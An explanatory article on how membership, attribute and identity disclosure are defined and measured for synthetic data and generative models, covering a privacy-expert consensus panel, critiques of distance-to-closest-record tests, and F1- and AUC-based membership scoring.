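# Membership and Attribute Disclosure as Tests for Training-Data Leakage in Generative AI Models

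## What are membership, attribute and identity disclosure, and how do they relate to memorisation?

Generative AI models learn from examples and then produce new material that resembles them. Language models do this with text, and tabular models can use hospital records to produce artificial patient records. When the examples describe real people, users can learn facts about those people from the model. Researchers call this training-data leakage, and their tests for it use quite different definitions of a leak.

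Statisticians who publish data have dealt with a similar problem for decades, under the name of statistical disclosure control. They sort leaks by what an outsider, the adversary, learns about a particular person, the target. In membership disclosure, the adversary determines that the target's record was in the training data. In attribute disclosure, the adversary infers a sensitive fact about the target from the released data or model. In identity disclosure, the adversary attaches a real identity to a record. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) uses this three-way split, and its expert panel supported measuring membership and attribute disclosure.

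### Ana and the HIV clinic

Suppose an HIV clinic keeps a table in which each row records one patient's age, sex, postcode, year of diagnosis and viral load (the amount of virus in the blood). The table covers all 1,000 of its patients. The clinic deletes the names, trains a generative model on the table and publishes the model. Ana is a 43-year-old patient at the clinic, and her employer is curious about her.

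If the employer works out that Ana's row was in the training data, that is membership disclosure. He also learns her diagnosis without reading anything from her row, because everyone in the table has HIV. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) note more generally in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that knowing a patient's record helped to train a clinical model for some disease can reveal that the patient has it. Pilgram and colleagues point out that the employer learns the diagnosis only if he was unsure of it beforehand. If he had picked his targets from a list of people he knew to be HIV-positive, he would learn nothing new about their status from their membership.

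Attribute disclosure happens when the employer learns Ana's viral load, whether or not he finds her row. *Measuring Risk*, a chapter of an online guide to disclosure control, gives the example of a hospital whose published data show that all female patients aged 56 to 60 have cancer. Anyone who knows that a 58-year-old woman is a patient there can then tell that she has cancer. Similarly, if the clinic's model produces a high viral load for every artificial woman in her forties from Ana's postcode, an employer who knows Ana attends the clinic can infer that hers is high without working out which row is hers.

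Identity disclosure occurs when an adversary correctly matches a row to a person, as when the employer picks out Ana's row. Deleting direct identifiers, such as names and passport numbers, makes this harder because each of them can identify a person on its own. Quasi-identifiers remain, which are facts that the adversary probably knows already, such as age or postcode. *Measuring Risk* gives the example of "male", "14 years" and "married", which reveal little separately but together may fit only one person. If F people share a combination of quasi-identifiers, the chance of matching a row with that combination to the right person is 1/F. If 200 women in the city share Ana's age and postcode, the employer's chance is 1 in 200. If he also knows that she is a patient, and only four of those women are patients, his chance rises to 1 in 4.

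So knowing that someone is in a dataset also helps an adversary identify their record. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, a 2005 primer for US federal agencies, explains that sampling protects people partly because outsiders cannot be sure who is in the sample. An adversary who identifies someone's record learns everything else in it.

Identity disclosure is the type that applies least well to generative models, because an artificial patient's record doesn't belong to a real person. *Anonymize or synthesize?* (Johann, Otte and colleagues, 2024), a study of heart-failure data, notes that outsiders usually cannot link artificial records to specific people, but that membership and attribute inference remain possible. Identity disclosure can still occur if a model fits its training data so closely that it reproduces a real record.

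### Memorisation, generalisation and extraction

The three types of disclosure describe what an adversary learns, whereas memorisation is a property of the model. A model memorises a training record when it retains information specific to that record, beyond what it could predict from general patterns. It generalises when it predicts well for records outside the training data. A record in the training data is a member, and a comparable record outside it is a non-member. Most arguments about leakage depend on comparing members with non-members.

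Suppose the clinic's model has learned that patients with many years of treatment nearly always have an undetectable viral load. An employer who knows how long Ana has been in treatment can then guess her viral load, and he would guess just as well if Ana had always gone to a different clinic. Shokri and colleagues argue that the maker of a useful model cannot prevent such inferences, because the correlation holds for the whole population, including people whose data the maker never saw. They therefore ask only what the model reveals about its members beyond what it reveals about anyone else.

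Now suppose Ana is an exception. She stopped treatment, her viral load is 48,316, and the model fills in that number when her employer supplies her age, postcode and year of diagnosis. No general pattern would produce that number, so the model has memorised something about Ana, and her employer has learned a sensitive attribute because of it.

An extraction test for memorisation prompts the model and counts a leak when the output reproduces training text. An identity-focused extraction test counts only identifiers, such as names, email addresses and telephone numbers. It would find no patient names in the output of the clinic's model, because the clinic deleted them before training. The employer could still learn Ana's diagnosis from her membership in the training data, and could infer her viral load. A clean result would show that the clinic had removed the names properly, but it would show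 little about how much the model had memorised.

Extraction tests can also overstate memorisation. If the output matches something short and common, such as "undetectable", the model might have produced it without ever seeing the training record.

### Error rates and AUC

A membership test usually gives each record a score, such as how closely the model's output fits it, and classifies the record as a member if the score exceeds a threshold. To find out how good the test is, the tester runs it on records whose membership status is known. For example, four members might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four non-members might score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

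| Call it a member if the score is at least | Members flagged | True-positive rate | Non-members flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 of 4 | 100% |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since in the last row the test flags every member only because it flags everyone.

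The ROC curve plots one rate against the other as the threshold moves, and the area under it, the AUC, summarises the test in one number. The AUC is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member. Here the member has the higher score in 13 of the 16 member and non-member pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

AUC can hide severe leakage that affects only a few people. If a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members recognises 20 members with certainty and guesses about everyone else, its AUC is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. That is barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, yet the test reveals with certainty that those 20 people were in the training data. It therefore helps to report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate as well as the AUC, especially where a model memorises a few unusual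 records and generalises over the rest.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about how far one person's record can affect what comes out. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with privacy budget ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Let S be the set of outputs for which a membership test returns "Ana was in the data". The inequality then limits the test's true-positive rate to at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. With ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148, so at the same false-positive rate the limit exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. Pilgram and colleagues report that real deployments have used values of ε from 0.1 to above 18. At ε = 18, the factor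 is about 66 million. A model trained with that value may leak very little in practice, but the guarantee is too weak to show it.

*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) explains that this guarantee protects against membership disclosure first, and that protection against attribute and identity disclosure follows from it. If Ana's row barely affects the output, neither do the values in it. And if the adversary can establish neither that her record is there nor what it contains, he has nothing to re-identify. The guarantee requires adding noise, often enough to make the data unfit for the clinic's purpose.

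### Where the distinctions came from

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a very broad definition of disclosure, which a US government subcommittee adopted in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978). Under this definition, a disclosure happens whenever a release lets someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without it, even if that person did not take part in the survey. One of the subcommittee's examples is a small table of benefit recipients by county and race, in which all 30 recipients in one county are black. Anyone who knows a recipient there learns that person's race, even though the table has no individual rows. Given this breadth, the subcommittee warned that insisting on zero risk would end a large share of the releases that agencies were making.

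In the late 1980s, Duncan and Lambert's *The Risk of Disclosure for Microdata* divided disclosure into three types. Identity disclosure is merely associating a person with a record. Attribute disclosure is learning something reliable about the person through that link. Inferential disclosure, which corresponds to Dalenius's broad notion, needs no link. Under this scheme, the employer who learns Ana's viral load without finding her row has made an inferential disclosure, though most writers on synthetic data would now call it attribute disclosure.

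Membership disclosure was not on the list. The 2005 primer still treated it as a side issue, stating that revealing that someone took part in a survey "may or may not violate confidentiality requirements". That probably made sense for the surveys the agencies had in mind, since being one of roughly 7,000 households in an energy-use survey is hardly sensitive.

Genetics changed the picture. Medical researchers used to publish, for groups of patients with some disease, how common each genetic variant was in the group, on the assumption that averages over many people hid every individual. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they did not. For each variant they took three frequencies: the person's own (0, 0.5 or 1), the group's, and that of a reference population of similar ancestry. They then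 computed

D = |person − reference| − |person − group|.

If Ana carries two copies of a variant that has a frequency of 30.0% in the reference population and 30.1% in the group, D is 0.001, which is too small to be useful by itself. But her DNA shifts the group's frequencies slightly towards her own at every variant, and these shifts add up across hundreds of thousands of variants. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people's DNA, the method identified every contributor with no false positives, even when each supplied only around 0.1% to 1% of the total. It made mistakes in two-person mixtures, where it flagged contributors' relatives.

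This case shows membership disclosure without identity disclosure. A list of variant frequencies contains no personal records to attach a name to, but someone who already has Ana's genotype can tell that she was in the patient group. Database researchers worked on the same threat, and *Design of a Privacy-Preserving Data Platform for Collaboration Against Human Trafficking* (2020) describes one measure of it, δ-presence, as a gauge of how well an outsider can use a public dataset to infer someone's presence in a private one.

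Shokri and colleagues applied the question to machine learning, and describe it as essentially the same problem as finding a person in a mixed pool. They attacked classifiers, models that sort records into categories, using only the outputs the classifiers gave for records sent to them. They first trained imitations of the target model, called "shadow" or reference models, on data they controlled. They then used the shadow models' outputs for known members and known non-members to train a second model to tell the two apart. Against classifiers trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's. On Texas hospital discharge records it was over 70%. A model that does much better on its training data than on new data is easier to attack, but they found that such overfitting was not the only reason the attack worked.

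Researchers have never used these terms quite consistently. Homer and colleagues wrote that pooled statistics "do not mask identity", meaning what privacy researchers would now call membership. In *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data*, Goncalves, Ray and colleagues (2020) treat "identity or membership disclosure" as a single risk, that an intruder recognises that a person is in the confidential dataset. *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data*, a systematic review, gives a reason for the overlap: in theory identity disclosure implies membership disclosure, so researchers do not always evaluate them separately. Finding Ana's row proves that she was in the data, but membership disclosure does not imply identity disclosure, since an employer can be sure she was in the data without knowing which row is hers. Someone who reads a low "identity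 disclosure" risk in a health paper therefore has to check whether the number measures identity or membership disclosure.

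## What did privacy experts agree on for synthetic data, and why did they set identity disclosure aside?

A data holder who wants to publish synthetic patient records can choose from many privacy measures. Pilgram and colleagues cite a survey that describes more than eighty. They suspect that many studies that generate synthetic health data never test its privacy partly because there is no agreement on which measures to use. In 2024 they therefore ran a Delphi study, in which experts score a list of statements anonymously, see the rest of the group's scores, and then score the statements again.

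### How the panel reached agreement

Lisa Pilgram and Khaled El Emam, of a children's hospital research institute in Ottawa, designed the study. They took 11 names from the editorial board of the journal *Transactions on Data Privacy* and the committees of the conference Privacy in Statistical Databases, and nominations added nine more. Of these 20 people, 13 agreed to take part. Pilgram drafted a long critical report on existing measures, the panellists revised it, and experts from six privacy and health regulators commented on it. The organisers turned its conclusions into statements, which all 13 panellists scored in each of three rounds, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Over those rounds the organisers reworded, added and dropped statements in response to comments, and the list shrank from 15 to 11.

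Scoring stopped when scores were stable from one round to the next, whether or not the panellists agreed. For each statement, Pilgram and colleagues compared successive rounds with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired scores have shifted in one direction, and counted p > 0.05 as stable. This avoids pressing panellists to agree, but with 13 people it is a weak check of stability. In the exact two-sided version of the test, p cannot fall below 0.05 unless at least six panellists change their scores, so five could have changed theirs in the same direction and the statement would still have counted as stable.

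A statement reached consensus if the middle half of its scores spanned no more than one point, and the panel agreed with it if the median was above 3. Ten statements met both criteria. The eleventh, which proposed a numerical threshold for acceptable membership risk, got a median of exactly 3, and the organisers recorded this as consensus on uncertainty. El Emam had used that threshold in his own earlier work, so the panel did not simply approve everything the organisers proposed.

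| Recommendation | What the panel agreed | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Base the measures on quasi-identifiers, which the data holder chooses | 4 |
| R2 | Score every record, not a pre-selected group of "vulnerable" ones | 5 |
| R3 | Do not report stand-alone similarity to real records as a measure of privacy | 4 |
| R4, R5 | Match membership tests to a realistic adversary, and compare them with guessing | 4, 5 |
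| R6, R7, R8 | Judge attribute inference on members against a non-member baseline | 5, 5, 4 |
| R9 | Do not rely on ε unless it is close to 0 | 5 |
| R10 | Report results for single synthetic datasets and across several | 5 |

These are the journal's numbers. The preprint of March 2025 orders the statements differently, so that its R4 is the journal's R3.

### What to measure, and on whom

R1 concerns what the adversary knows. Many measures compare whole records, which assumes that the adversary knows every fact about the target. Pilgram and colleagues found that this is not the worst case, although testers often defend it as such. They took ten datasets, mostly hospital records, and treated 50,000 records from each as the population. They trained a generator on 10,000 of these and drew 10,000 targets for the adversary from the same population. The adversary called a target a member if some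 synthetic row matched it. They repeated the attack for every possible subset of the 20 columns, 1,048,575 per dataset. On average, the attack did worse as the adversary used more columns, and even the best attack became much weaker when it had to match all 20.

This happens because a generator changes details. If Ana's employer looks for a synthetic row that matches her age, postcode, year of diagnosis and viral load, one altered value is enough to hide her. If he matches only on age and postcode, he may still find her. A test that uses every column can therefore make a leaky dataset look safe.

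Two of the 13 panellists still disagreed with R1, mainly because the choice of quasi-identifiers is subjective. Obesity is visible in a photograph, for example, whereas a patient with the kidney disease interstitial nephropathy may not recognise the term. The first-round wording called for quasi-identifiers "rather than" complete records. The final wording allows quasi-identifiers to include every attribute if the tester states that assumption, so the recommendation now mostly requires testers to disclose what they assume.

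Under R2, testers should score every record, not just the rare ones, because a record can be rare in its quasi-identifiers and ordinary in everything else. If Ana is the only 43-year-old patient in her postcode and her viral load is undetectable, like most patients', her employer can easily pick her out but learn little he couldn't have guessed.

A later experiment provides good evidence for R2. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on 1,000 records from a US census dataset and ran a membership test against each one. The test's AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54. They had also used a scoring method to pick the 100 records most likely to be vulnerable, which could include at most half of those 200.

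But testing everyone takes a lot of computation, as this particular test needs 1,000 reference models for each target record. Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, prefer to look for the worst case directly. They plant canaries, artificial records designed to be as exposed as possible given the dataset and the generator, and found that attacks succeed much more often against these than against typical records. This conflicts with R2 less than it may seem to, because the panel objects to guessing in advance which real people are most exposed, whereas a tester who designs canaries is probing the generator for weak points.

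In R10, the panel recommends reporting both the result for a single synthetic dataset and the average and spread over several, because testers often don't know in advance which decision their results will be used for. A generator produces a different dataset each time someone samples from it, so a single result may be due to chance. Someone judging a trained model should therefore report the average and spread, while someone deciding whether to release a particular dataset mainly needs the result for that one.

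R9 covers differential privacy, whose guarantee weakens as its budget ε grows. Pilgram and colleagues found that researchers do not agree on what counts as a small ε. One paper uses 0.1, another calls anything under 3 low, and a third accepts anything under 10. The panel concluded that unless ε is close to 0, testers should run the same disclosure tests on differentially private data as on any other. Two panellists were unsure because they thought "small" would be a fairer requirement than "close to 0". After the first round, the organisers dropped an earlier, much stronger statement that testers should prefer generators without differential privacy.

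### Distance to the closest record

R3 is the recommendation most relevant to identity disclosure because it discourages the measures people have used to approximate it. Similarity measures are the most common privacy measures for synthetic data, and the best known is distance to closest record (DCR). For each synthetic row, the tester finds the nearest row in the training data, usually by adding up the differences between numbers and counting the categories that don't match. The tester then does the same for real records left out of the generator's training data. In the usual version, the synthetic dataset passes if its closest 5% of rows are no closer to the training data than the closest 5% of the left-out records. The test assumes that a generator that copies its training data will produce rows unusually close to it.

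Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) reviewed the privacy measures of leading synthetic-data companies and found that many rely on this kind of similarity. Pilgram and colleagues name Amazon Web Services and MOSTLY AI among those that use it.

The panel objects to these measures mainly because a synthetic row can be close to a real one without revealing anything. Suppose a table of 1,000 people has only two columns, sex and whether the person is an expert on privacy metrics, with the four combinations equally common. Any useful generator will reproduce all four, so every synthetic row will exactly match about 250 real ones. A distance measure would treat this as severe leakage, but an adversary would have only a 1 in 250 chance of matching a row to the right person. One synthetic row can also be the closest match to many real records, which may be a different risk from being the closest to one.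 A row can also match someone's quasi-identifiers but get the sensitive facts wrong.

According to those objections, distance measures raise false alarms. Yao and colleagues show that they also miss real leaks. They combined three generators with three datasets, for nine set-ups and more than 10,000 synthetic datasets in total. In seven of the nine set-ups, every synthetic dataset passed the DCR test and two similar ones. They then attacked 100 outlier records in each set-up. For each record, they trained reference models, half with the record and half without it, and counted how many synthetic rows matched it on random subsets of columns. They trained a classifier on these counts to tell whether the record had been in the training data.

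In most set-ups, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a sizeable share of these outliers, and above 0.8 for some, even though the datasets had passed. In the set-up with the highest failure rate, 12%, the attack did about as well on the datasets that passed as on the full set.

The DCR test also missed leakage from newer generators. Yao and colleagues trained ten models each of TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, two diffusion models for tables, which build each row by gradually removing noise. All 20 datasets passed the test. But for every TabDDPM model and more than half of the ClavaDDPM models, an attack that used the models' internals identified more than 20% of members with no false positives among 200 non-members. Average distance did not track leakage either. The strongest correlation was 0.47, but it was in the wrong direction, with more leakage at greater distances, and with ten models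 it could easily be chance.

Their clearest example is the only person in the US census data whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". That country appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when they trained a generator called CTGAN on data that included this person's record, and in none when they left the record out. Anyone who knows this can tell from that one value that the person was in the training data. The DCR test misses this because country is only one of 15 columns, and the synthetic rows with that value weren't the closest ones to the person's real record.

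These attacks assume a strong adversary who has plenty of similar data and can train many models. Pilgram and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that real adversaries have access to a model's internals or to large auxiliary datasets. This affects how much risk can be inferred from the AUC figures for a typical release. The distance tests are still inadequate, since the Dutch example requires only a little knowledge of one person and of how the generator picks its values.

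### The argument about identity

The case for setting identity disclosure aside starts from the fact that synthetic rows are not linked to real people. An anonymised table still consists of real people's rows, with some detail removed. If Ana is in the table and three rows match her age, postcode and year of diagnosis, one of them is hers, so her employer has at least a 1 in 3 chance of learning her true viral load by picking one at random. Synthetic data do not guarantee that chance, because a row that matches Ana on those details may contain a viral load that no patient has.

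In their background report, Pilgram and colleagues then ask what an adversary gains from a match. Suppose Ana is the only patient with her combination of quasi-identifiers, and one synthetic row has it. If the row also gives her true viral load, 48,316, the adversary has learned a sensitive fact about her, which is attribute disclosure. If the row gives "undetectable", he has learned something false about her health, but he may still infer from her rare combination that she was in the training data, which is membership disclosure. A measure therefore tests attribute disclosure if it checks whether the sensitive values are right, and membership disclosure if it ignores them. Identity disclosure adds nothing beyond these two.

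The argument about what an adversary can learn is good, but it has weak points. The background report is too quick to count membership as learned whenever a unique target matches, because a generator can produce Ana's combination without having trained on her data. The study also assumes that the training data contain no names or other direct identifiers that would show whose row it is. The report accepts that wrongly claiming to have identified someone can hurt them, but treats this harm as separate from the vulnerability of the data. If Ana's employer wrongly decides that a row is hers and acts on it, the framework does not count this as a disclosure.

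Some researchers measure identity disclosure by counting replicated uniques, which are records that have unique quasi-identifiers in the training data and also appear in the synthetic data. Pilgram and colleagues say that such measures give only a lower bound on the risk, because they leave out records that share their quasi-identifiers with one other person, even though those records can still be at high risk. They also point out that someone who is unique in a sample may share quasi-identifiers with many people in the wider population. Including such people makes the count too high, so the count is a true lower bound only if the tester knows who is unique in the population, which testers rarely do.

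### What the panel did not decide

The paper's abstract reports consensus on "the importance of membership and attribute disclosure", but the panellists never scored that claim. The preprint's appendix lists the statements from each round, and in none of them were the panellists asked to choose membership and attribute disclosure over identity disclosure, or to rank the three. The scored statements cover how to measure membership and attribute disclosure well. The closest to identity disclosure is R3, which rejects similarity measures but doesn't mention identity. The view that membership and attribute disclosure are the suitable types comes from the background report. All 13 panellists revised that report and co-authored the paper, so they presumably accept the view, but it has less backing than the ten recommendations.

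The panel also did not conclude that identity disclosure is harmless. Pilgram and colleagues write that a model that overfits its training data may still reveal an identity, and they list identity measures as future work because no current one applies meaningfully to synthetic data. The panel didn't consider replicated uniques. The four literature reviews behind the study either did not mention them or classified them under similarity, so the paper's criticisms of replicated uniques are commentary, not a consensus finding.

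The study covers tables in which each row is one person. Its background report explicitly excludes language models, and the paper says text and images were out of scope. Without a panel vote on the point, the paper adds that the good practices "very likely" carry over, though the ways of measuring disclosure may differ materially.

The panel was also fairly narrow. The initial names came from two venues in the same research community, statistical data privacy, and the organisers left out lay people and ethics committee members because they wanted technical judgements. El Emam helped to design the study and also scored the statements, as did a colleague from his institute. He owns shares in a company that acquired his synthetic-data business, and Pilgram's slides on the study promote a newer spin-off from El Emam's laboratory that sells privacy assessments of synthetic data. This doesn't make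 the recommendations wrong, and most of them rest on arguments that anyone can check. But a panel of people who attack machine-learning models professionally might have scored a different list of statements.

### Tools that still measure identity

The widely available R package synthpop, which generates synthetic data and measures its risks, still reports identity disclosure, although the panel set it aside. The package measures it through replicated uniques, the people who are unique in both the original and the synthetic data. *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2026) demonstrates this on 5,000 records from a Polish survey on quality of life, with sex, age, region and size of settlement as the quasi-identifiers. About 48% of people are unique in the original data, and about 15% are replicated uniques. The share of replicated uniques ranges from 13.6%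 to 14.9% over five synthetic datasets, and testers should report this kind of spread under R10.

Raab and colleagues accept that identity disclosure may matter less when every value is synthetic. They keep the measure because identification is an important factor in attribute disclosure. Data holders can also act on it by using synthpop to delete replicated uniques before release, and Raab and colleagues cite an example in which this barely affected the data's usefulness.

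The same demonstration also supports the panel's argument, however. For 34% of the original records, the synthetic rows with the same quasi-identifiers all gave a single depression score, so an intruder would think he had found the answer. That score was correct for only 9.5% of all the original records, so an intruder who trusted these matches would be wrong about 72% of the time. This error rate is reassuring about the risk that he learns the truth, but much less so about what he might do with a wrong answer.

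Another R package, *riskutility*, offers more than 30 risk measures. It groups them under identity, attribute and membership disclosure, and adds a fourth threat, memorisation, which it defines as a generator reproducing training records verbatim or nearly so. The labels vary between tools. Pilgram and colleagues treat "singling out" a person as part of identity disclosure, whereas riskutility lists its singling-out test under membership.

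To detect memorisation, riskutility uses distance measures, including DCR. Its documentation cites *The DCR Delusion* to warn that passing these tests does not guarantee privacy. This is a reasonable compromise if users read the warning. Yao and colleagues accept that distance measures can catch the most severe cases, such as a dataset that consists mostly of copies. But verbatim copying is only the crudest kind of memorisation. The generator that repeated "Holland-Netherlands" had retained something specific to one record without reproducing the whole record.

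### How far any test can go

The panel recommends replacing poor measures with better ones. In *Empirical privacy metrics*, a talk from June 2024, Desfontaines agrees that similarity measures are poor but raises a problem that also applies to the better ones.

His objections to similarity measures partly overlap with the panel's. These measures average over everyone, so they can miss outliers, and they assume an adversary who already holds the real records and only wants to match them to synthetic ones. They can also give opposite results when the same generator is rerun on the same data. A generator can even pass by keeping its synthetic records far from the real ones while still revealing private information. In his example, a tracking app tried to hide a person's location by scattering 400 points around it, all outside a circle, so the empty circle revealed where the person was.

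More fundamentally, a successful attack sets a minimum for the risk, but a failed one shows very little, because a better attack might work. This applies to membership and attribute tests as much as to DCR. Haney and colleagues had some success attacking every combination of dataset and generator they tried, including the many that open-source measures on default settings had rated safe. No single attack worked best in every case, and small technical choices changed the scores a great deal. The researchers conclude that a low score is hard to interpret, because it could mean either a safe generator or a weak test.

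Desfontaines proposes pairing such tests with differential privacy, which gives an upper bound on the risk, while attacks give a lower bound. At the time, he worked for Tumult Labs, a company that helps organisations use differential privacy, so he too had a commercial interest. But his position is closer to R9 than it first appears, because he accepts that useful synthetic data often needs a large ε and that relying on the guarantee alone then feels "a little iffy". They still differ in that R9 calls only for running the tests, whereas Desfontaines would not treat a test that finds nothing as evidence of safety without a mathematical bound.

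## How is membership disclosure scored for a synthetic dataset?

To score membership disclosure, a tester simulates an adversary who has the synthetic dataset and a list of targets and guesses which targets were in the training data. The tester knows the right answers and counts how often the guesses are correct. Pilgram and colleagues describe two main ways to simulate the guesses. In one, the adversary looks for synthetic rows that match each target and guesses "member" if there is a match. In the other, the adversary trains a classifier to recognise the traces that a particular target leaves in synthetic data.

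### Matching targets to synthetic rows

Matching is the more common method, largely because it needs only one trained generator and some held-back records. El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022), in *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data*, examine the usual procedure. The tester splits the real table at random, trains the generator on one part and holds back the rest, then picks targets from both parts. For each target, the tester finds the synthetic row that differs from it in the fewest columns. If the number of differing columns is at or below a threshold (El Emam and colleagues use five), the simulated adversary calls the target a member.

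Two rates describe the result. Precision is the share of people called members who really are members, and recall is the share of members whom the adversary finds, which is another name for the true-positive rate. Most testers combine them into the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either of them is low.

Testers had usually made half of their targets members, which El Emam and colleagues show can give quite inaccurate scores. If the training data contain n people from a population of N, an adversary who picks targets at random from that population should expect a proportion p = n/N of them to be members. El Emam and colleagues treated four real datasets as populations, trained generators on 5,000 to 25,000 records, and simulated an adversary who drew 1,000 random targets. The tester's estimate agreed with the adversary's actual F1 score only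 when a proportion p of the tester's targets were members. For 5,000 records from a Washington hospital dataset, where p is 3.9%, the estimate using that proportion was 0.148 and the actual score was 0.146.

### The relative F1 score

F1 also depends on p when the adversary learns nothing from the synthetic data. Suppose he ignores it and calls a random share q of his targets members. His precision is p and his recall is q, so his F1 is 2pq/(p + q). This rises with q, so his best option is to call everyone a member, which gives

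naive F1 = 2p/(1 + p).

El Emam and colleagues therefore rescale the attack's score so that 0 means no better than calling everyone a member and 1 means perfect:

relative F1 = (F1 − naive F1) / (1 − naive F1).

R5 in the panel's list follows from this: testers should report F1 relative to an adversary who guesses.

| Share of population in training data (p) | Naive F1 | Attack F1 | Relative F1 | Attack F1 at which relative F1 reaches 0.2 |
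|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

In this example, the synthetic data with an F1 of 0.70 helped the adversary less than the data with an F1 of 0.30. The correction also changes how some older results look. Goncalves and colleagues reported precision of around 0.5 and recall of around 0.9 for most generators on a small set of breast cancer variables, which gives an F1 of 0.64. Precision stayed near 0.5 even when the adversary called everyone a member, so about half of the targets seem to have been members, and that strategy would have given an F1 of 0.67.

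Both attacks in the table fall below 0.2, the threshold the panel gave a median score of "uncertain". El Emam and colleagues took the number from earlier researchers, who had accepted a 20% improvement over a naive baseline, and offer no other argument for it. Pilgram and colleagues say an acceptable value depends on how sensitive the data are, what harm could follow and what people consented to, which a single number for all datasets can't reflect.

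The relative score also has problems that a better threshold would not fix. El Emam and colleagues applied it to synthetic versions of seven cancer trials. Six of the scores were negative and the highest was 0.052, so they judged the risk acceptably small. The lowest was −1.42, for a trial with 773 patients out of an assumed population of 1,310. There p is 0.59 and the naive F1 is 0.74, so the attack's F1 must have been about 0.38. They interpret a negative score as meaning that an adversary does worse with the synthetic data than with the naive approach. But an adversary who correctly named 23% of the members and no non-members would also get an F1 of 0.38. That is probably not what happened, but the score cannot rule it out, because missing most of the members gives a low F1 even when every person named is a member.

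The rescaling also doesn't fully remove the dependence on p. Suppose a test flags half of all members and 10% of non-members. Its relative F1 is 0.07 if p is 1%, 0.29 if p is 10%, and −0.13 if p is 50%, although the test is equally good at telling members from non-members in all three cases. El Emam and colleagues advise testers who are unsure of the population's size to use a lower figure, saying that this overstates the risk. In this example, a lower figure raises the score if it moves p from 1% to 10%, but reduces the score if it moves p from 10% to 50%.

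The size of the population is often debatable. For a colon cancer trial with 1,543 patients, El Emam and colleagues used the 27,526 people in similar trials as the population, which gives a naive F1 of about 0.11. *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, a 2024 study led by El Emam, instead used the 1,365,135 people living with colorectal cancer in the US for a colon cancer dataset. With that population, the naive F1 for the first trial would be about 0.002.

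AUC avoids this problem because it compares members with non-members regardless of how many there are of each. Pilgram and colleagues agree that it needs no correction for guessing. They also suggest giving precision more weight than recall where false accusations are especially harmful, but they leave the choice of performance measure to future research.

### Which population the targets come from

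The value of p depends on whom the adversary is curious about. If the tester draws targets from the HIV clinic's 1,000 patients, every target is a member, because the clinic's table covers all of them. Then p and the naive F1 are both 1, and the relative F1 is undefined because its formula divides by zero. But Ana's employer starts from a list of his staff, so he would learn something new from her membership.

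Pilgram and colleagues simulated this difference with figures for Ottawa. They drew 1,000 training records from the city's 2,172 young people with HIV, then drew 1,000 targets either from the same 2,172 people or from all 322,835 young people in Ottawa. About 460 targets should be members in the first case but only about three in the second, where the attack's precision was much lower.

Suppose the test again flags half of the members and 10% of the non-members. Among 1,000 targets with HIV, it would flag about 284 people, of whom about 81% would be members. Among 1,000 young people overall, it would flag about 101, of whom one or two would be members. The real difference might be smaller, because people without HIV may resemble the synthetic rows less. But when only three in 1,000 people are members, a test would need an extremely low false-positive rate for most of the people it flags to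 be members.

Current tests draw their targets from the same population as the training data, as in the first simulation, so membership can reveal only something about the sample, such as which drug the participants in a study took. But researchers often justify these tests by saying that membership would reveal a target's diagnosis, which is possible only if the targets include people without the condition. For example, El Emam and colleagues' 2022 paper assumes that targets come from the same population as the data, but it also describes a study of HIV patients in which membership reveals that someone has HIV.

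Under R4, testers should therefore measure membership disclosure only if the adversary would learn something new about targets from that population. In Pilgram and colleagues' example, a vaccine trial recruits from the general public. An opponent of vaccination who finds out that someone took part learns that this person probably favours vaccines.

This makes reports less misleading, but it leaves no standard test for the employer's case. The clinic can't simulate the employer because it has no records of city residents who aren't its patients.

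### Training a classifier with reference models

A match between Ana and a synthetic row may be a coincidence, because the generator could have produced that row without her. Reference models deal with this by measuring how much her record changes the output. Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, set out the procedure, which for Ana would be:

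1. Collect many datasets of similar real records, none of which includes Ana.
2. Train the generator on each one, produce a synthetic dataset from it and label it "without Ana".
3. Add Ana's record to each of the original datasets, repeat the training and label the results "with Ana".
4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of synthetic dataset apart, as Yao and colleagues did using counts of matching rows.
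5. Apply the classifier to the synthetic dataset under test.

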